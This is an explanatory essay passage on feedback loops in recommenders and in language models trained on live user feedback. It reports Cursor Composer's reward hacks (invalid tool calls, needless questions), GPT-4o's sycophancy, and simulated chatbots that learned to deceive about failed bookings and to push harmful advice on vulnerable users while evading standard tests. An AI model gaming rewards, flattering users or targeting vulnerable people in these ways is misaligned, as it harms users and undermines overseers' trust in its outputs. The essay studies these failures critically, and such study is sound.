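Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, made the opposite assumption. In their simulation, a user's interest in an item is a number μ, and her chance of clicking is

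1 / (1 + e^(−μ))

Each time an item is shown, the user's μ moves by up to 0.01. For many items, clicking raises μ and not clicking lowers it. A user whose μ starts at 0 initially clicks half the time. If an item moves μ by the full 0.01 each time, then once she has clicked it 200 more times than she has passed it over, her μ is 2 and she clicks 88% of the time.

Jiang and colleagues proved that, under fairly weak conditions, interest in an item of this kind eventually becomes extreme if the service keeps showing it. The recommender affects only the speed. A random recommender was the slowest of the five they tested, two bandit algorithms were faster, and one that knew the user's current interests exactly was faster still. The fastest always showed the items that changed the user most quickly, and it also earned the most clicks in the long run. In this model, Russell's first two claims are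 true by assumption. Jiang and colleagues note that usually nobody knows how real people's interests change.

Both simulations end with people choosing from a narrower range, in one because of the recommender's lists and in the other because their tastes changed. Records of what people chose are therefore weak evidence for either explanation.

The recommender may not even be the cause when users' consumption narrows. In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) built a simulation from records of Amazon purchases and of listening on the music site Last.fm. Simulated users follow a recommendation for a fixed fraction of their choices and otherwise choose for themselves, and the recommender retrains every month for two years. At the end, groups of users who followed more recommendations often had more varied consumption, especially in music. But individual variety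 fell over time in every group.

One study concludes that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume. However, variety also fell in a group that never followed a recommendation, so the recommender can't have caused that group's decline. A more likely cause is the rule for independent choices, which draws 40% of the options from things the person has chosen before and another 40% from whatever is popular. Without that group for comparison, anyone measuring variety before and after would have blamed the recommender for a decline that also happened without it.

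### Twenty years of Amazon book ratings

Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, looked for signs of influence in real data, namely public ratings of books on Amazon from 1998 to 2018. The idea was that a company with an interest in predictable customers might make it harder for them to change their preferences. Rystrøm measured this difficulty with Barrier-to-Exit, which Rakova and Chowdhury had introduced in 2019. The calculation has four steps:

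1. Multiply each star rating a user gives by how well the book fits a category, such as thrillers, and add up the results for each period. This is her score for the category.
2. Work out her normal range, which is her recent average score plus or minus two standard deviations.
3. Find cases where her score rises above this range and later falls below it, and count each as a change of preference.
4. Add up all her scores within the range between those two points. The total is the Barrier-to-Exit.

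If a reader's scores for thrillers pass through 4, 5 and 3 on the way down, the barrier is their sum, 12. If they pass through only one 4, the barrier is 4. A higher barrier is supposed to mean that she had to do more to show that her preferences had changed.

Among about 50,000 users, the barrier rose by 1.8% a year after adjusting for how many books people had rated, which compounds to about 43% over 20 years. Because the sample is large, the trend is unlikely to be due to chance, though there were few observations from the early years.

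But the data don't show that Amazon's recommender caused the trend. They contain no record of what Amazon recommended and no comparison group of customers who bought books without recommendations. Amazon's system also relies heavily on browsing and purchases, which the ratings only partly reflect. Any other change over those two decades could have contributed, including changes in which books were available and who chose to rate them. A 10% rise in everyone's star ratings, for example, would by itself raise the scores and the normal range together, making the barrier 10% higher even though nobody had found it harder to change.

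The measure also covers only people who rated more than 20 books and whose scores moved from high to low. It leaves out people whose preferences never changed, though a recommender that kept people's tastes from changing would have had its greatest effect on them. Rystrøm acknowledges many of these problems and says the study provides no "smoking gun" for manipulation.

Rystrøm also cites a 2014 study of MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues that did compare people who followed recommendations with people who didn't. The range of films shrank slightly over time, but less for those who followed the recommendations. This suggests that real people's choices can narrow without a recommender causing it, as the simulated shoppers' choices did. It doesn't prove that recommendations slow the narrowing, because people chose for themselves whether to follow them.

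### People who act for the algorithm's benefit

Clicks and ratings are also unreliable evidence of taste because some people use them to influence what they see next. A listener may skip a song she enjoys because she doesn't want a feed full of similar ones.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested this with a music player built for the study. The 657 people in the final sample each listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Half expected personal recommendations at the end, and the other half thought the study was about the general population's taste in music. Before the second session, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no such information. The player actually chose every song in both sessions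 at random.

People who thought likes mattered most liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who thought listening time mattered most. Expecting personal recommendations also led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes and to skip three more songs within the first five seconds. They seem to have given up some listening to teach the algorithm faster.

Participants might have been doing what they thought the researchers wanted, particularly when the instructions mentioned likes. Cen and colleagues reply that people who expected recommendations also used the player's other buttons more, although no instructions mentioned those. People told that listening time mattered also gave fewer likes than people told nothing, which suggests that they had started out believing that likes count. However, the information about likes had no more effect on people who expected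 recommendations than on those who did not, which is puzzling if people were trying to improve their recommendations.

A ten-minute session with an unfamiliar player can't show how common such behaviour is on real services. But in a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants said they did similar things elsewhere. Some used private browsing to keep certain choices out of their history, and others kept separate accounts for different moods.

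The groups heard songs drawn at random from the same collection, and participants were randomly assigned their instructions, so differences in taste can't explain the gap in likes. If users of a real service came to believe that only viewing time counted, they would probably press "like" less often too, and a model retrained on those likes could underestimate their interest in things they enjoyed as much as before.

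## What happens when language models are trained on live user feedback?

A language model has many more ways to get positive feedback than a recommender does, because it writes its own output instead of choosing among items that other people have made. It can solve the user's problem, but it can also flatter her, hide a failure from her or end the conversation while she is in a good mood.

Several companies have trained language models, or parts of the systems around them, on their users' reactions. The table orders the cases by how directly those reactions affect a model's weights.

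| System | What the feedback trains | Time between updates | Does the system keep learning in service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, which suggests code | The language model | 1.5 to 2 hours | Yes |
| Cursor Composer, a coding agent | The language model | About 5 hours | Yes |
| ChatGPT with GPT-5 | A router that picks which model answers | Described only as continuous | Only the router |
| Meta AI, in an experiment | A reward model, which then scores the chatbot's replies in training | One training run | No |
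| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | The language model, through one of several reward signals used before a release | Weeks or months | No |

Only the two Cursor models are clear cases of online learning by a language model. Feedback on one release of GPT-4o could help train the next, but people decided when to train and what to release.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab predicts a programmer's next edit whenever she types or moves the cursor, and she can press the Tab key to accept the suggestion. In 2025 the model handled more than 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson and colleagues.

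Wrong suggestions are distracting, so the model has to learn when to suggest nothing. One solution is a second model that predicts whether the user will accept a suggestion and hides the unpromising ones. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had a filter of this kind in 2022, with 11 inputs and a cutoff of 15%. Cursor instead trained the suggestion model itself with a reward that makes bad suggestions costly. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns on average

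0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion is therefore worthwhile only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance gains 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. Rewards of 0.9 and −0.1 would move the threshold to 10%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on whether the model can go on to suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

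Releasing a new version and collecting the on-policy data for the next update takes Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and programmers accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and programmers would again accept about 30. Unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to 49, and the simplified reward would double, from 5 to about 10.6. The new model mostly left out suggestions that people would have rejected, as the reward was designed to make it do. However, Jackson and colleagues don't describe a randomized comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from other changes.

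Tab could also get more reward if programmers became more willing to accept its suggestions. If their chance of accepting a certain kind of suggestion rose from 20% to 30% as they got used to it, the average reward for showing it would rise from −0.05 to 0.05. But the reward in the simplified version covers only the response to the current suggestion, so training doesn't reward Tab for building the habit. The habit could still form by accident, as in the example of the myopic learner that drifts from item A to item B. Tab would then train on the responses of people it had already influenced, because Cursor made it the default for its users. The published figures don't show whether any of this happened. The acceptance rate could have risen because suggestions got better or because programmers got less careful, though the drop in the number of suggestions makes better suggestions the more likely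 explanation.

### Composer and its two reward hacks

Composer does larger jobs than Tab. At a user's request, it reads files, runs commands and edits code throughout a project. Companies usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues explain in a March 2026 post that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, and that training on live use avoids having to simulate either.

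Each cycle begins with billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions with the current version of Cursor's model. Software converts what the users did into rewards, and a training program uses them to adjust all the model's weights. Cursor releases the new version if automated tests show that it hasn't become noticeably worse at coding. The cycle takes about five hours. Most users respond to an edit within an hour, so the data stay fully or almost fully on-policy. Because the rewards are noisy, each update needs a large batch of them.

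In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that remained in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error and don't say how long the test ran. An edit may also remain because nobody checked it, but a slightly better and faster agent is the simpler explanation for all three changes.

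Training also produced two unwanted behaviours. The first involved tool calls, the commands an agent uses to open files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call. In a formula like REINFORCE's, this has the same effect as giving the example a reward of zero, since neither changes the weights. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, and the agent would succeed at some task one time in five. A real attempt then gets −0.6 on average, so an invalid call, which gets 0, is the better choice. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

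The second behaviour was asking needless questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it lost nothing for code it did not write, so training favoured asking a clarifying question whenever an edit looked risky. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never penalised Composer for asking too many. Engineers noticed that Composer was editing less and less, and changed the reward.

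Tab also gets zero reward when it shows no suggestion. This works because the user didn't ask for one, so the user loses little if Tab shows nothing when it is uncertain. But a programmer who asks Composer to fix a bug still has the bug if Composer only asks a question or makes a broken tool call.

Both hacks exploited the way Cursor recorded reward and did not require any change in users, so they were reward hacking but not user tampering. The programmers wanted the same code as before, but the reward function did not detect that they had not received it.

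Although live training gives a model more to exploit, Jackson and colleagues argue that it also makes hacks harder to get away with, because real users trying to get something done won't tolerate them, whereas in a simulation they just raise the score. This is a good argument about failures that users notice and dislike, but Cursor caught the needless questions by monitoring the rate of edits, not through users' complaints. The argument also doesn't cover behaviour that users like but that is bad for them, or a change in what they like.

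Cursor planned to extend the method to agents that work alone for hours, which would get feedback less often but on finished jobs. It was also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. Both plans could strengthen the incentive to change users, because the first would base the reward on a longer period and the second would base it on feedback from a smaller group of repeat users. Nothing published about Composer suggests that it has acted on such an incentive.

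### Other ways of learning from use

SpaceX has since bought Cursor for $60 billion, completing the purchase in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. By the end of November, the product had become Grok Build, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*. Cursor's *Grok 4.5* describes a model trained jointly with SpaceXAI, partly on trillions of tokens of recorded interactions between developers and coding agents. Training on stored records is not online learning, so Grok 4.5 isn't evidence that the five-hour cycle has continued.

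A company can also train only part of its system on live feedback. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that sends most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 system card*, the router trains continuously on signals that include when users switch models manually, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness. This feedback affects which model answers but not what either model writes, so the router resembles a bandit choosing between two articles. If people stopped switching because they had grown used to weaker answers, the router would get the same signal as if it had chosen well. Measured correctness partly guards against this because it need not depend on users' opinions.

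A language model can learn from use without a reward. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes extracting lessons from the text of a model's interactions, training the model to absorb them, and redeploying it to collect more. No program scores the interactions, so the model has no reward to raise by changing its users. It might still influence them by accident and then learn from what they write afterwards.

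### Meta's love reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a reply to attach a heart, which the company calls a Love Reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained new versions of the chatbot to earn more of these hearts. Users give hearts to only about one reply in 1,000, often when ending a conversation on a good note.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who give more of them are more likely to come back. When the share of replies a person hearted on their first day was ten percentage points higher, their odds of still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher. For the thumbs-up button, the odds were 5% higher. This is only a correlation, and people who enjoy talking to chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often.

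Han and colleagues trained the chatbot on hearts indirectly, through a reward model. They trained this model on a million logged replies, including 100,000 with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get one. They then had the chatbot write four replies to each prompt and trained it on the one that scored best. For other prompts, they used two further reward models, for helpfulness and safety, which they had trained on the judgments of paid annotators. They compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts.

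| Version | Helpfulness weight | Safety weight | Hearts weight | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | n/a | n/a | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The changes in hearts come from an A/B test in which each version answered at least a million prompts. Per million replies, the baseline got about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The researchers put the 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's gain at roughly 1% to 19%. Their calculation treats every prompt as independent, but they assigned whole users to each version, and one user may send many prompts. A correct interval would probably be wider and might include zero. This matters much less for the aggressive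 version because its 28% gain is so much larger.

Safety scores also fell, by a similar amount for both versions. The 16% drop in the helpfulness score seems inconsistent with the paper's introduction, which describes the 28% gain as compatible with maintaining helpfulness and safety. The later discussion acknowledges that some trade-off is unavoidable. One reason is that users rarely give hearts to refusals, even appropriate ones, so the reward model sometimes penalized refusals that were right. It was also poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones.

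The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The new versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions and were quicker to end conversations. In the logs, replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as others to get a heart, probably because people give hearts as they leave. The aggressive version went further, saying goodbye when a user typed gibberish and again when she typed more.

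These farewells can account for very little of the 28% increase. Even if each one still doubled the chance of a heart, raising their share of replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. The rest presumably came from the friendlier tone and other changes. A farewell at the wrong moment may not have led to any more hearts, because the reward model had learned only that farewells and hearts were correlated, not that farewells caused hearts.

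The chatbot could earn all this reward without changing its users, who liked warmth and tended to give hearts at the end of a chat before Meta trained any model on their feedback. The chatbot also didn't learn during the A/B test, because its weights were fixed by then. If Meta had retrained the reward model on reactions to the new versions, Meta might have found that badly timed farewells don't earn hearts. False but cheerful replies would have been harder to detect, because a user who believes such a reply may give it a heart anyway.

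### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI publicly released a model with a problem similar to the one in Meta's experiment when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how a model release became sycophantic. In training, the model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and an update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For this release, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

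OpenAI has not published the weights of its signals, but an example with invented numbers shows how a small change in weight can change which reply scores higher. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 10% of the total score, the honest reply scores 0.77 and the flattering one 0.63. At 40%, the honest reply scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. The flattering reply scores higher once the weight of the thumbs ratings passes one third, even though the main signal's scores have not changed.

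Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the favourable user data, a decision it later called wrong.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and tested a handful on users. Users responded best to a version known internally as HH, which also made them more likely to come back each day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to praise people, but OpenAI gave more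 weight to the test results.

Complaints began as soon as everyone had the update. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided to withdraw it. That night the company changed ChatGPT's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The A/B result and the complaints are compatible, since most people may have liked the praise a little while a vocal minority found it ridiculous. An average would then favour the new version. But the episode undermines the idea that live users will expose a model that games its reward. The users in the test approved of the flattery, and their approval helped get the model released.

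It is unclear how much the thumbs data contributed to the failure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams investigating it concluded that the cause was training that gave too much weight to exchanges users had liked. OpenAI more cautiously describes the thumbs signal as one of several changes that may have combined to cause the failure. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, so the version OpenAI restored had problems too. This suggests that the April thumbs signal made an existing tendency worse.

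In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That explanation fits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which people give right after a reply. It fits the A/B test less well, because HH also did better on daily return, and people can come back for weeks to a chatbot that flatters them.

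Choosing which version to release by how often people return is a weak outer feedback loop, like A/B testing in recommenders. It could favour a version that made people dependent on it just as easily as one they found useful. OpenAI continued to pursue this measure. In October 2025, after OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model, the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

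Some users do seem to have changed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters link these cases to the spring and summer of 2025 as a whole, but HH was in use for only a few days. The cases are serious evidence that a sycophantic chatbot can be dangerous to some people, but they don't show how often one causes a crisis, because people who are already unwell may turn to a chatbot more. The same problem affects a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes.

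Even where ChatGPT changed a user's beliefs, no published evidence shows that training rewarded it for the change. Users pressed thumbs-up on praise because they already enjoyed it. Those who became attached to the chatbot might then have pressed thumbs-up more often, but nobody has reported whether they contributed noticeably to the training signal.

### Simulated users who reward harmful advice

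Six months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of training in a fully closed loop in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. A language model talked with simulated users, who rated its replies. An update then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the new version talked with more simulated users. Other language models played the users because running such experiments on people would have been expensive and possibly unethical.

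Williams and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as their main model, a small open model that its developers had trained to behave safely. They used four settings, with 128,000 different opening situations.

| Setting | What earned good feedback | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talk resembling therapy | Support for a harmful wish the user already had | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
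| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Claim success, or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A pleasant experience after taking the action | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user | Agree more strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. Training might not have produced it, because the method tries new behaviour only through random variation in a model's replies, and the safety-trained Llama model rarely behaved badly at the start, except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

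In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most of the simulated users sensible, so that they gave positive feedback for sound advice. The remaining, vulnerable users were dependent on the chatbot and easily convinced, and they gave positive feedback when it supported their harmful wishes. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while advising everyone else properly.

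To see why, suppose that 20 of 1,000 users approve only of encouragement and the other 980 only of sound advice. Giving everyone sound advice earns 980 good ratings, encouraging everyone earns 20, and giving each group what it approves of earns 1,000. That is only about 2% more than sound advice alone earns, but the model can gain it by changing its replies to just those 20 users, without losing any other ratings. To do this it must be able to recognize them, and in the experiment it could recognize such users from descriptions of their character. Williams and colleagues report that the result also held when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

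Targeting makes the problem hard to detect. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and in the 2% case there was no difference. When the researchers let a model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, so its stated reasons were a poor guide to what training had reinforced.

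Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to prevent it, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data, although it improved the models' scores on the standard tests. Using another language model as a filter to remove harmful conversations before training reduced the harm in some settings. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter had more difficulty recognizing this as harmful.

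In three of the four settings, the model exploited users' existing desire for encouragement or agreement, or their inability to see that a booking had failed. Only the advice setting rewarded the model for changing the behavior of the people who rated it. These users began undecided, the model's advice made them more likely to take the risky action, and taking it improved the ratings they gave later in the same conversation. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic, because its users always enjoy the harmful action. The model also influenced only a single decision within two turns, not lasting preferences. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and produced no clear increase in harm.

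The central assumption is that some real people would rate such replies well, and later evidence partly supports this. The Meta study found that hearts and safety scores tended to trade off against each other, and users in OpenAI's A/B tests preferred a model that validated them too readily. A study by Wen and colleagues, which involved real people and appeared at about the same time as the simulations, also supports the assumption. It found that training on human ratings can teach a model to convince evaluators that wrong answers are right.

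A vulnerable group of 2% is also plausible. Altman has described the share of ChatGPT users at risk of serious problems as very small. Mental health professionals interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries pointed to research suggesting that 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. OpenAI's analysis after August 2025 found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people. These figures measure different things, and none measures how many people would reward a chatbot for harmful advice. But Williams and colleagues found little sign that the effect weakened as the vulnerable group shrank.

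Neither Meta nor OpenAI has reported a deployed model that singled out vulnerable users in this way. Their published results are mostly averages over all users, which would hardly change if a model had done so. Meta's breakdown by type of conversation is more relevant, but it shows only that hearts increased most in emotional conversations, where users would naturally welcome a warmer tone most. A better test would use pairs of conversations that differ only in signs of the user's vulnerability, and check whether the model's replies to each pair differ more after training on feedback than before.

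## Can a learner be kept from profiting by changing its users?

A company could test a finished model for manipulation and retrain it if it fails, but such tests can miss a lot. The simulated chatbot that encouraged harmful wishes in 2% of its users did as well as the original model on standard tests. Most proposed remedies instead try to set up the reward during training so that changing a user doesn't increase the learner's reward.

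### Scoring the learner as if its users had not changed

Designers can't easily write a reward for something like a person's political beliefs, because they would have to rank beliefs from good to bad. A system with an incentive to change those beliefs could also do harm. Farquhar and colleagues call such parts of a user's state "delicate" and propose removing the learner's incentive to control them. Their method, a path-specific objective, computes the reward as if the recommendations had not affected the delicate state.

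In a causal diagram, a recommendation can affect later reward by two routes:

recommendation → user's preferences → later reward

recommendation → everything else about the user → later reward

A learner can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows in the causal diagram leads from its action, through that thing, to its reward. The path-specific objective therefore removes every arrow from the recommendation to the user's preferences, and scores the recommendation using the preferences the user would have had after some default action. This changes only the scoring, so real recommendations can still change the user's preferences.

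Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person and takes the short path. A path-specific learner scores each choice as if the person were still standing there, which makes the short path worth nothing, so it takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short path. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, its average reward rose from 1 to 1.43, because random actions sometimes pushed the person into the river and the agent then took the short path.

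The same thing can happen with the two items from earlier, where each showing of B makes the user more likely to click on it. A planner shows B because it brings 7 clicks over ten visits, while A brings 5. If the score holds her chance of clicking on B at its current 0.4, B is worth only 4 clicks, so the learner shows A. This objective removes the incentive to change her, but random showings can still do so. Once two of them have raised her chance of clicking on B to 0.6, the learner switches to B, as the myopic learner did.

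A company could instead score every choice by the preferences the user had on her first day. The learner would then stay with A, even if she had come to love B through a friend. Farquhar and colleagues consider it most principled to use the preferences she would have had under a trusted default policy. In their news simulation, where the default was a random recommender, this reduced drift slightly more than the cruder versions. Each version added less than 15% to training time, but none stopped the drift.

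The method is therefore safe only where accidental effects seldom do harm, a property Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many directions. But they concede that stability fails if the articles that most interest a reader also happen to radicalize her, as reallyeli suggested extreme political posts might.

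The scores are also hard to compute. Nobody can observe how the same user would have clicked both with and without the change in her preferences. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone aren't enough beyond a single step. A company would need a simulator of its users, and simulators tend to contain their designers' assumptions about how people change.

### Why no time horizon is safe

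It is much simpler to give the learner no credit for later reward. Accidents and outer loops can defeat this remedy, and it also rewards the learner for showing clickbait. Suppose the service also has an item C with a misleading headline. Its chance of a click starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.1 with each showing, down to 0.2, as the reader stops trusting the site.

| Visits counted | Clicks if the service shows only A | Only B | Only C |
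|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |

A short horizon favours C, which damages the reader's trust, and a long one favours B, which changes her tastes. A, which leaves her as she was, does not come out ahead at any horizon. With different numbers, A could come out ahead over some range of horizons, but a company would have to know how fast its readers change to find that range.

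Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 work on changing reward functions, use this pattern to reconcile researchers who recommend short horizons with others who recommend long ones. A longer horizon lets a learner discover slower forms of influence and gives them time to increase reward, but it also exposes the learner to their downsides. For a simple class of cases in which a change in the user can't be reversed, they prove that a long enough horizon always creates an incentive to change users if changed users bring in more reward per visit than the service could ever get from unchanged ones.

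Companies have nevertheless moved towards longer horizons, often for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues say YouTube explored them partly to avoid clickbait, and they also cite a 2023 system that uses reinforcement learning to raise user retention on a very large short-video service. Google's advertising auction accounts for the future clicks lost by showing a poor advert, and Spotify has judged week-long tests by 60 days of listening. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

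Google's measure is the easiest of these to defend because its engineers had found that the quality of the adverts was driving the change they were rewarding. Retention is much less specific, and the flattering version of GPT-4o also raised it.

### Keeping preferences where they are

A company could also tell the learner not to change anyone's preferences at all. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, work out what this would take. In their model, arrows of equal length represent the user's preferences, p, and each item, q. The match between them, p·q, is 1 if the arrows point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. After each recommendation, the user's preferences become

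p + η(p·q)q

rescaled to the original length. The number η sets how impressionable she is. She moves towards items she likes and away from items she dislikes.

If the closest item lies 30° from her tastes and η is 0.1, the first showing turns her tastes about 2° towards it, and after 20 showings they are within 5° of it. The match rises from 0.87 to almost 1. Always showing people their favourite item therefore changes their tastes, and a learner rewarded for the match earns more reward as a result, without any planning. In this model, nearly any item that a user mildly likes can have the same effect if the service repeats it often enough.

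Now suppose another item lies 30° to the other side of her tastes. A random, even mix of the two items pulls her both ways, so she stays close to where she began. The match stays at about 0.87, so the service gives up about 13% of the reward by leaving her tastes alone. Dean and Morgenstern prove that a suitable mix can hold preferences almost still if the service knows her initial preferences, she becomes less impressionable over time, and there are items on the right sides of her tastes and not too far from them.

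The result is purely theoretical, and the mix works only if people drift towards what they like, which someone who gets bored with familiar topics would not do. The goal is also doubtful. A music teacher who left every pupil's tastes unchanged would probably be a poor one, and Carroll and colleagues observe that changing the user may be the whole purpose of a tutoring program or a therapy chatbot.

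### Whose preferences should count?

If some changes to users are welcome, the reward has to distinguish them from unwelcome ones. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to ignore that instruction and order her a burger. An assistant trained to maximize her future satisfaction might learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that works better than nagging. Alice would end up satisfied, but her earlier self would be appalled.

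Carroll and colleagues describe cases where a learner can change its users with a family of reward functions, R_θ, instead of the single reward function of ordinary reinforcement learning. Here θ is the state of mind from which a person judges what the system does. The learner's actions can change θ, and the same actions can rank differently under different values of θ, so the designer has to choose which values to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of making that choice.

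| Preferences used to score each action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those she has at that moment | Rewards making her easier to satisfy |
| Those she has at the end | Rewards persuading her that it was all for the best |
| Those she had at the start | Can trap her in her old preferences |
| Those she would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping her improve on them |
| Those of the moment, with changes allowed only if they would have happened anyway | May permit almost nothing |
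| Those of the moment, counting only the next step | Still rewards clickbait |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which set that is |
| All those she could come to have, each of which must find the system at least as good as no system | Often permits only doing nothing |

Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning mostly use the user's preferences at the time of each recommendation, since those are what her clicks reflect. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, who does not want conspiracy videos. The first one subtracts 100 points from the learner's reward but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which each further video adds 100. The learner breaks even after the second video and is ahead from the third.

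Using Bob's initial preferences would protect him, but doing so does not always protect people. A therapy chatbot trained on a patient's initial preferences might encourage the unhealthy thoughts he arrived with. Using initial preferences can even reward a change the person comes to regret. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a life he then hates.

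The rule in the bottom row, which Carroll and colleagues propose themselves, is the most cautious. It would keep conspiracy videos from Bob because he objects to them now. But a demanding course that he dreads now and would later be glad to have taken could have identical numbers, and the rule would keep that from him too. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics alone may not identify the right objective. This seems correct, since the same numbers can describe either education or indoctrination.

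Users themselves may be able to distinguish welcome changes in their preferences from unwelcome ones. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, criticize both path-specific objectives and the penalty on unsafe preference shifts for ignoring whether people welcome a change. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. A recommender could slowly introduce that researcher to mushroom dishes, but it should not try to change the tastes of people who are content to dislike mushrooms.

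Ashton and Franklin suggest asking users for consent. Before showing an item, the system would give the user a warning, somewhat like a film classification, of how the item was likely to change her. It could also show her what it has inferred about her, such as a love of 1970s musicals, and let her say whether that is right.

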